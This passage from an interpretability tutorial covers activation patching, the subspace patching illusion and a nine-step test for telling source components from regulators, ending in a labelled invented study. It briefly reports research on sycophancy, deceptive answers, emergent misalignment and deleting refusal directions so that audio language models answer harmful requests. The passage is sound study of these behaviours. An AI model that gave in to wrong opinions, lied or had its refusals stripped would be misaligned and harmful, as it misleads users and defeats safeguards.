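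Ten of the 12 unstable components were single attention heads in layer 39 with small effects. Results for the residual stream and whole attention blocks were stable. A claim about one head therefore needs testing with several sets of donors, while a large effect from a whole layer is less likely to depend on which donors are drawn.

### The subspace patching illusion

After finding an effective layer, a researcher may try to narrow the effect down to one direction. If v is a direction of length one, patching it changes the target activation h to

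h′ = h + (vᵀh_donor − vᵀh)v

Patching along a direction v replaces the target activation's component along v with the donor's and leaves the rest unchanged. Makelov and colleagues show that such a patch can change the model's answer through a pathway the model does not normally use.

Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden units, (x, 0, x), and computes its output as twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, since it is always 0. Only the third carries the signal. With a target input of 1 and a donor input of 5:

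| Intervention | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Patch the third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Patch the first and second units fully | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Patch the diagonal between the first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Delete that diagonal | (0.5, −0.5, 1) | 0 |

Patching along the diagonal direction takes the difference between the inputs' values at the first unit and writes half of it into the second unit. The patch therefore produces the donor's output, even though the third unit carries the signal in the unpatched network. The last row shows that deleting the diagonal with the earlier formula breaks the network, so subspace ablation can also make an unused direction look necessary.

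Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in the 12-layer GPT-2 small, on the earlier task of choosing between "Mary" and "John". They optimised a direction in the layer-8 MLP so that patching it would make the model favour the wrong name. This patch reduced the difference between the two names' logits by 46.7%, whereas patching the whole MLP activation increased the difference by 8%. After they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero, the patch reduced the difference by only 13.5%.

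A direction in the residual stream after the same layer passed both checks. Patching it reduced the difference by 140.7%, so the model favoured the wrong name on average. With the part that the main name-copying heads could not read removed, the patch still reduced the difference by 127.5%, and patching the entire residual stream reduced it by 123.6%. The residual stream is less prone to the illusion because it carries everything that earlier layers have written at that position, so no signal can bypass the patch as it can with an MLP.

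Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. Makelov and colleagues note that the labels in the toy network are somewhat artificial, because rotating its axes makes the diagonal the direction that carries the signal. Given this objection, the label alone is not enough reason to reject a direction, but patching the whole component is still a useful check on whether the model ordinarily uses that direction.

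The board-game and sycophancy studies and Mazaheri's main test all replaced the whole residual stream, so the subspace illusion does not explain their results. The more serious concern is that replacing the whole stream copies everything in it.

### The late-decision studies reconsidered

The board-game result is close to what would happen if the patch copied a finished move. The model finds the best move on 72 of the target boards. If it does about as well on the donor boards, a perfect copy would transfer the best move in about 72 pairs. The patch transferred it in 66.

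The control with unrelated boards could be evidence against copying, but Nagar and Tan describe its result in two ways. In one description, the unrelated board's own move transferred in only 12 cases. That would be surprising if the patch carried a finished move, because a finished move should transfer from any board. In the other, they say only that the unrelated board changed the prediction in 12 cases. If this means the prediction switched to the paired board's best move, we would expect a low figure even if the patch did copy a finished move.

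The null results at layers 13, 17 and 21 are also hard to interpret, because later layers can read the target board again. Another reason for caution is that a single early patch can fail even when patching every later layer as well works. Shih and colleagues copied the final token's activation from a prompt with correct examples into one with shuffled examples, and found that doing this at one early layer had less than 2% of the effect of doing it at that layer and all later ones.

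Nagar and Tan also added a direction that represents whose turn it is, but the model never switched between X's and O's moves. The patching experiment didn't vary whose turn it was, since the same player was to move on both boards. The study supports the claim that by layer 25 the answer position contains enough information to determine the move in most pairs. Labeling the squares differently on the donor and target boards would help show whether that information represents a square or a finished answer.

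The sycophancy patch is weaker evidence because layer 32 is the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Patching it raised sycophancy to 47%, which is about what copying the output would produce. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), the extended version of the paper, reports that Llama agreed with 46–49% of wrong opinions from users who also described their expertise. These descriptions made little difference to the rate. In Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers patched layer 27 of 28, which leaves very little computation after the patch.

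The logit-lens results still show that the user's answer overtakes the correct one at about layer 19 of 32 in Llama and about layer 22 of 28 in Qwen. These are the layers where the preference becomes readable as an output, but the model may form it earlier. Layer 19 is also slightly before the last third of Llama's layers.

The MMLU experiments tested only questions with a correct answer, so the pattern may not extend to every kind of sycophancy. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B represents agreement about facts and agreement about opinions more separately than Gemma-3-12B does.

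Mazaheri's lookup test is the best evidence that late layers contribute to a decision. After a patch at layer 42 of 64, the model often chose the letter that the target's table assigned to the donor's language. The donor run had a different table, so the model must have selected that letter after layer 42, using the language that was already available by then.

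## Telling a source from a regulator, step by step

A late patch can copy an answer that the model has already finished, and a late deletion often changes nothing visible, so neither test alone reveals a component's job. A sequence of nine tests does better, because each step removes one explanation for the result:

1. Confirm that the intervention changed the intended activations. This rules out a coding error or an edit that never took effect.
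2. Train a fresh probe on the edited activations, at that layer and later ones. If it fails, surviving copies that such a probe could read can't explain a null.
3. Compare the effect with that of matched random directions. This rules out general damage.
4. Delete the direction at several layers, or several candidate components, together. This rules out backup among those sites.
5. Put the deleted component back. If the behaviour returns, side effects of the edit did not cause the loss.
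6. Vary the component's strength in both directions. This rules out an effect that appears only at one arbitrary value.
7. Test prompts on which the intact model is close to switching. This rules out a null that arises because every prompt was far from the threshold.
8. Measure a graded score as well as the yes-or-no outcome. This rules out a hidden change in strength or confidence.
9. Check unrelated behaviours. This rules out a component that everything the model does depends on.

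### Checking the deletion

Ablation code can delete the wrong values without raising an error. Huang audited existing code for zeroing one attention head at a time in GPT-2 small. The code zeroed a slice of the attention block's output, but the block had already mixed its heads by that point, so each slice contained contributions from every head. When the slice was zeroed before the mixing instead, the effects across the model's 144 heads had a correlation of only 0.057 with the original ones, and the two lists of the five most influential heads had no head in common. Researchers can catch this error by checking that the intervention changes only the intended values and that switching it off restores the original output exactly.

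An edit can also fade before it reaches the rest of the model. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) studied models that attach a speech encoder to a text model, to find which part the refusal of harmful spoken requests depends on. They measured a refusal margin, which compares the scores of openers such as "I'm sorry" and "Sure" at the first token of the reply. Deleting a direction inside the encoder left the margin unchanged. Foo and Lee treat this null result as uninformative because only 2–3% of the deleted component survives the encoder's final normalisation and pooling, so the text model received almost the same input as before.

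The random control in *From Behavior to Mechanism* is more informative. Removing the fitted direction at all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B reduced the number of derailed replies, which ask for clarification instead of answering, from 21 to 9 of 50 in one comparison and from 23 to 5 of 50 in the other. Removing a random direction left 19 and 23. The random deletion still changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 replies, so it affected the output but had little effect on derailing.

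The next check is to refit the probe after the deletion, since Jiang found that deleting one direction usually leaves the variable readable. The 9 and 5 derailed replies that remained in Llama could come from surviving copies of the variable or from a separate cause.

### Choosing the random control

A single random draw is a weak control. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) removed one random subspace and found that misaligned answers fell by 0.7 points, with an interval from −7.0 to +7.6. The paper notes that one draw does not give a distribution, and that removing the random subspace took away much less of the activation's squared length than removing the chosen one.

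Huang compared the five selected heads with 1,000 random sets of five heads, and with another 1,000 random sets that had the same spread across layers as the selected heads. If k of B random sets match or exceed the selected heads' effect, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). No set did in either comparison, so p was about 0.001 for each. Huang had selected the heads on one half of the examples and measured their effect on the other half, so heads that scored well by chance during selection did not inflate the result.

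Ablating a random subspace can also do as much damage as ablating the chosen one. This happened in 6 of 42 comparisons in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), so the damage in those six is not evidence about the chosen directions.

Real activations have structure that random directions lack, so a stricter control uses a direction fitted to an irrelevant contrast. Foo and Lee fitted directions between sets of benign prompts. Deleting these changed the refusal margin by 0.47 on average and by 1.89 at most, while deleting random directions changed it by no more than 0.02. The main effect, −7.10 at layer 16 of 28, is far larger. But their benign prompts came from templates, and when they refitted the direction with naturally worded ones, the effect shrank to −1.79. This is still much larger than the average control effect but slightly smaller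 than the largest, so much of the original effect may come from how the prompts were phrased.

### Several layers or components together

Deleting a direction at one layer shows only whether the model needs it at that layer. In Qwen2.5-Omni, Foo and Lee's direction separated harmful from benign requests almost perfectly at every layer they tested in the text model. Deleting it at layer 8 lowered the refusal margin by only 0.10. Deleting the directions at layers 8 to 15 together lowered the margin by 6.01, which is 85% of the effect at layer 16 in the same run.

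Self-repair is one possible explanation, but the joint deletion included layers 14 and 15, which have large effects of their own (−2.51 for layer 14). Deleting only layers 8 to 13 would better test whether the early layers matter together.

Joint deletion can also reveal small contributions that add up. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. In one model, 21 attention heads favour background knowledge over what the image shows. Deleting all 21 changed some answers, and 85.5% of those stayed the same whichever single head was deleted. Single deletions still lowered the score of the knowledge-based answer relative to its rival. In another model, the share was only 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

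Testing every combination of heads is impossible, so researchers often build a set step by step. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) keeps the chosen heads switched off and adds to the set whichever remaining head causes the largest further loss. This can find a head whose role another head had hidden. But the search starts from the 30 heads with the largest individual effects, so it could still miss two heads that back each other up completely.

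### Restoring the component

If deletion causes a loss, restoring the component should undo it. With G as the refusal margin, Foo and Lee define

recovery = (G_restored − G_deleted) / (G_intact − G_deleted)

At layer 16, deletion lowered the average margin from 6.85 to −0.25. For each prompt, Foo and Lee then took the component along the direction at the last position and restored that single number at every position. On a scale where 1 means complete recovery, recovery averaged 0.950, compared with 0.000 for a random direction.

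The method partly guarantees high recovery, because putting back exactly what the deletion removed, at the same place, must restore the original run whatever the component does. Here the restored value was correct only at the last position, and the deletion had also rescaled the activations. The high recovery therefore shows mainly that the other positions and the rescaling contributed little to the loss.

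A better test of the component's role is to restore its average output over all prompts. A source's output has to differ between prompts that call for the behaviour and prompts that don't, and the average can't restore that difference. But a regulator that contributes the same amount on every prompt works just as well with its average output.

Restoring activity can also help where deletion has no effect. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) copied activity into models that had lost an earlier skill, which restored the skill in 19 of 32 cases. Deleting the coordinates that a probe used to read the skill, by replacing them with their averages, changed accuracy in none of the 32. The copied activity was therefore sufficient in those 19 cases, but the deletion results don't show that the probe's coordinates were necessary.

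### Varying the dose

Deletion tests a component at only one strength, which may be far outside its normal range. Ahmad and colleagues use a dose scale on which 1 is a neuron's original value and −1 is its value on the matching statement with the opposite truth value. Suppose a neuron's activity is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. Setting it to 0 corresponds to a dose of −4, far beyond the value either statement produces. The responses they found were linear but levelled off at doses beyond −1.

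A sweep in both directions gives a fuller picture. *From Behavior to Mechanism* added multiples of the derailing direction at layer 40 of 80, where activations had a median length of 12.1:

| Amount added | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derailed replies | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

The rate rose at every step, and replies stayed fluent at both ends. Together with the deletion results, this is good evidence that the direction affects derailing. It doesn't show whether the direction carries the model's judgement that a prompt is unclear or only lowers the threshold for asking a question, since either would make the rate rise.

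Very large pushes to a model's activations can give misleading results. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Gemma-2-9B was told to lie to a rival about a secret bit. On trials where the bit was 1, pushing its activations along a truth direction raised truthful answers from 41.9% to 52.4%. Doubling the push lowered the rate to 43.1%, which the paper attributes to general degradation. At an earlier layer, large pushes along either of two different directions completely controlled the answer, so the test no longer distinguished them.

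Splitting the results by content reveals more than the overall rate. In the same study, pushing Qwen2.5-14B along one direction raised the rate of truthful answers from 52.6% to 68.9% when the bit was 1, but lowered it from 18.6% to 11.4% when the bit was 0. The push therefore favoured the answer "1" whatever the truth was. A regulator that biases the answer would produce this pattern, but so would a source that represents the bit, because the push would move that representation towards 1 on every trial. Deleting the direction could distinguish the two, because the answer should still depend on the bit if the direction only adds a bias.

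### Prompts near the threshold, and graded scores

In the earlier threshold model, deleting a regulator was visible only on prompts near the point where the behaviour switches. Foo and Lee's results suggest the same pattern across models. Deletion moved the refusal margin by broadly similar amounts in four models, but with very different effects on what they wrote:

| Model | Margin before | Change | Implied margin after | Refusals that became harmful answers |
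|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | −0.25 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 4.08 | −5.56 | −1.48 | 49% |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | 5.43 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 8.18 | −6.03 | 2.15 | 0% |

Behaviour changed most in the two models whose implied margin fell below zero. The implied margins are only a rough guide, because the first two columns come from separate runs. Within each pair, the order of the behaviour changes also doesn't match the order of the margins, so other differences between the models must matter too.

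A study needs both a graded measure, such as the margin, and a yes-or-no measure, such as the count of harmful answers, because they measure different things. In DeSTA2.5, a researcher who used only the count would conclude that the direction has no role, and one who used only the margin would overestimate its effect on the model's replies. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the sign of the margin matched a judgement of the full text on 97% of replies when the margin was more than 3 from zero, but on only 70% of replies after deletion, when most margins were close to zero.

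The choice of graded measure also matters, because a fall in log-odds from 5 to 4 lowers a probability only from 99.3% to 98.2%. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026) therefore requires an effect on both probability and log-odds before it counts a component as important. Graded scores also help when the model never succeeds. GPT-2 small got none of Huang's arithmetic problems right, so ablation could lower the log-probability of the right answer but not the accuracy.

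### Other behaviours

A component that affects one behaviour may affect all the others too. Huang's five heads mattered more for copying words than for arithmetic, but the evidence for this difference was weak (p = 0.078) and weaker still in a larger run (p = 0.274).

It is best to decide what counts as selective before looking at the results. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, looked for features that detect grammatical errors and make ungrammatical sentences less likely. Such features would hold a behaviour back, so deleting them should make errors more likely. Hardy and Padó set three criteria that had to hold in the same layer:

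- Deletion makes ungrammatical sentences more likely, by more than deleting an equal number of random features does.
- The likelihood of well-formed sentences changes by less than 0.05 on average, and does not differ significantly from the random control.
- Deletion favours ungrammatical sentences over grammatical ones more than the random control does.

The study tested 13 types of grammatical error in six models. Depending on the model, between 6 and 13 types met the first criterion, which concerns ungrammatical sentences. With that criterion alone, the study would have reported error detectors in every model. But only one type in one model, GPT-2, met all three criteria with statistical significance. Most of the features evidently affected the probability the model assigned to sentences in general.

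Selectivity also needs a measure of size. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) steered models along separate directions for agreeing with false claims, agreeing with true claims and praising the user. They divided the change in the target behaviour by the larger of the changes in the other two, and counted a layer as selective if the target changed by at least 3 points and the ratio was at least 3. To avoid huge ratios from tiny side effects, they treated any side effect below 1 point as 1 point.

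Steering Qwen3-30B towards false agreement changed that behaviour by 16.6 points on average and the other behaviours by at most 1.0. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering changed praise by 38.8 points, but with a side effect of 7.9. Each behaviour remained steerable after the researchers removed the directions for the other two. This is strong evidence that the behaviours can be controlled separately, but steering doesn't show that the intact model needs any of these directions.

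### What to expect from each role

The table assumes that the deletion is complete and, except in the row on backups, that nothing compensates for it. "Regulator" here means one that adds the same amount to the score on every prompt. The table omits steps 1 and 2 because they test the intervention, so their results should be the same for all four roles.

| Test | Source | Regulator | Readout | Unused encoding | Predictions that coincide |
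|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with random directions | Larger effect | Larger effect on a graded score | Larger effect | No larger effect | Source, regulator, readout |
| Delete together with backups | Larger loss | Larger shift | Larger loss | No change | Source, regulator, readout |
| Restore each prompt's own value | Recovery | Recovery | Recovery | Nothing to recover | Source, regulator, readout |
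| Restore the average value | Differences between prompts stay lost | Recovery | Differences between prompts stay lost | Nothing to recover | Source, readout |
| Vary the dose | Behaviour follows the dose | Behaviour follows the dose | Output follows the dose | Flat until damage sets in | Source, regulator, readout |
| Delete, prompts far above the threshold | Behaviour lost | Behaviour stays | Output lost | Behaviour stays | Source, readout; regulator, unused |
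| Delete, prompts near the threshold | Behaviour lost | Behaviour lost or newly present | Output lost | No change | Source, readout, and a regulator that promotes the behaviour |
| Graded score after deletion | No longer follows the content | Same shift on every prompt | No longer follows the content | No change | Source, readout |
| Ask for the answer in another format | Still lost | Still shifted | Intact | No change | Readout, unused |
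| Check unrelated behaviours | Mostly intact | Often shifted | Changed if they use the same output format | Intact | Source, unused |

Several popular tests, including rescue with each prompt's own value and a simple dose curve, can't distinguish a source from a regulator. Restoring the average and checking whether the score still follows the content work much better. Changing the output format then distinguishes a source from a readout.

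Real regulators are often more complicated. A neuron that adjusts confidence may multiply all the scores instead of adding a constant. The gates in Gemma3-27B varied with the injected concept, so setting them to their average would not restore accurate detection. A single component can also be both a source and a regulator.

### Why a null result needs an interval

A non-significant difference shows only that the data are compatible with no effect. They may also be compatible with a large one. In the first half of the derailing experiment, deleting the random direction changed the label of four replies. The total fell from 21 to 19, so three replies stopped derailing and one started. For n prompts with b losses and c gains, an approximate 95% interval is

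(c − b)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With n = 50, 3 losses (b) and 1 gain (c), the change is −4 points and the interval runs from −11.8 to +3.8, though this approximation is rough with so few changes. An exact test gives p = 0.63, but the data are also consistent with a true drop of 10 points. For the fitted direction, with 14 losses and 2 gains, the same formula gives a change of −24 points and an interval from −38 to −10.

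When none of n prompts shows a change, the exact one-sided 95% upper limit on the rate of change is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That is 14% for 20 prompts, 5.8% for 50 and 0.3% for 1,000. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports a limit of 0.3 percentage points after 0 truthful answers in 1,000 trials. The model had also never answered truthfully before the intervention, so the test could have detected only an increase.

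Repeated replies to one prompt don't count as separate prompts. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) ran five conversations per question and calculated its confidence intervals by resampling whole questions. Treating every conversation as independent would usually make the intervals too narrow.

To claim that an effect is absent, a researcher should first choose the smallest effect that would matter, then show that the 90% interval lies entirely within that margin. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) did this for a possible confound in a sycophancy test. With 196 items, one model's result fell within a preset margin of ±4.5 points, so the paper calls it a confirmed null. With fewer items, the bound was ±15.2 points, and the paper calls that result unresolved.

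A margin calculated from the data afterwards is weaker because it shows which effects the data exclude, but not whether the remaining effects are negligible (*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, 2026). That paper estimates the smallest effect a study would detect 80% of the time as 2.8 standard errors, which is about 11 points for the random deletion above.

Very large samples create the opposite problem, because trivial differences become statistically significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) had more than 11,000 paired trials, so it reported the tightest margin its data supported.

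In Hardy and Padó's test on irregular word forms, deleting the chosen features in GPT-2 changed the average log-likelihood of well-formed sentences by 0.016, well within the limit of 0.05. Deleting random features changed it by 0.029. The chosen features had a smaller average effect, but they failed the criterion for well-formed sentences because the two effects differed significantly. It would have been better to require an interval within ±0.05.

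### An invented study of 200 prompts

The following study is invented. A 40-layer chat model answers 200 questions about household products, half of them hazardous. It begins 120 of its replies with a safety warning. At layer 34, a probe identifies hazardous products with 97% accuracy.

A researcher deletes the probe's direction at layer 34 and reruns the 120 prompts that produced a warning. The warning still appears on 119 of them, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model doesn't use the direction.

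**Steps 1 and 2.** The average component along the direction falls from 8 to 0, and 71 replies change their wording, so the edit did affect the model. But a newly trained probe still reaches 96% accuracy. The researcher therefore deletes four directions at each of layers 34 to 40, fitted separately for each layer. Newly trained probes now score between 48% and 54%, where chance is 50%. Warnings still appear on 118 of the 120 prompts.

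**Steps 3 and 4.** A hundred matched random deletions leave between 115 and 120 warnings, so losing two is not unusual. The exact 95% interval for the share lost is 0.2% to 5.9%. Two late attention heads became more active after the deletion, but switching them off as well still leaves 117 warnings. Incomplete removal and backup by those heads are now unlikely explanations. The directions could still be unused, or they could suppress warnings.

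**Step 8.** The researcher measures the log-odds of a warning on all 200 prompts. Deleting the directions raises them by 1.2 on average, with a 95% interval of 1.14 to 1.26, while random deletions change them by at most 0.1. The rise is the same for hazardous and harmless products, so the gap between the two groups stays at 4.1. The deleted directions therefore affect the score but don't supply the information that separates the groups.

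**Step 7.** Of the 80 prompts without a warning, 24 now produce one (30%, interval 21% to 41%). No random deletion adds more than three warnings. In the intact model, 23 of the 24 prompts had log-odds between −1.2 and 0. The first experiment could not have detected this effect because it included only prompts that already produced a warning.

**Step 5.** Adding back the deleted component's average, the same value on every prompt, removes 23 of the 24 new warnings. The directions therefore suppress warnings by a roughly constant amount, and the hazard information the probe found in them contributes little or nothing to that suppression.

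**Step 6.** The researcher multiplies the component by different factors, where 1 is the intact model:

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in log-odds | +1.2 | +0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| Warnings on 200 prompts | 142 | 131 | 120 | 108 | 97 |

The effect is steady in both directions. It also appears in another format, where the question is whether a product needs a warning and deletion raises the log-odds of "Yes" by 1.1. The directions are therefore not just a readout that produces the wording of a warning.

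**Step 9.** Accuracy on 100 general-knowledge questions falls from 81% to 80%, but the number of replies with a caveat on 100 investment questions rises from 31 to 44. The directions seem to suppress caveats in general.

To call the directions a regulator, the researcher still has to show that the content comes from elsewhere. Erasing the hazard information at layer 18 reduces warnings from 120 to 14, while random deletions leave at least 113. Copying that information from hazardous prompts into the 80 prompts without a warning produces a warning on 52 of them. The hazard information needed for a warning is therefore present by layer 18, and the model may have computed it earlier.

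The directions at layers 34 to 40 are a regulator. The model can give a warning without them, but it needs them to withhold one on about 24 of the 200 prompts.
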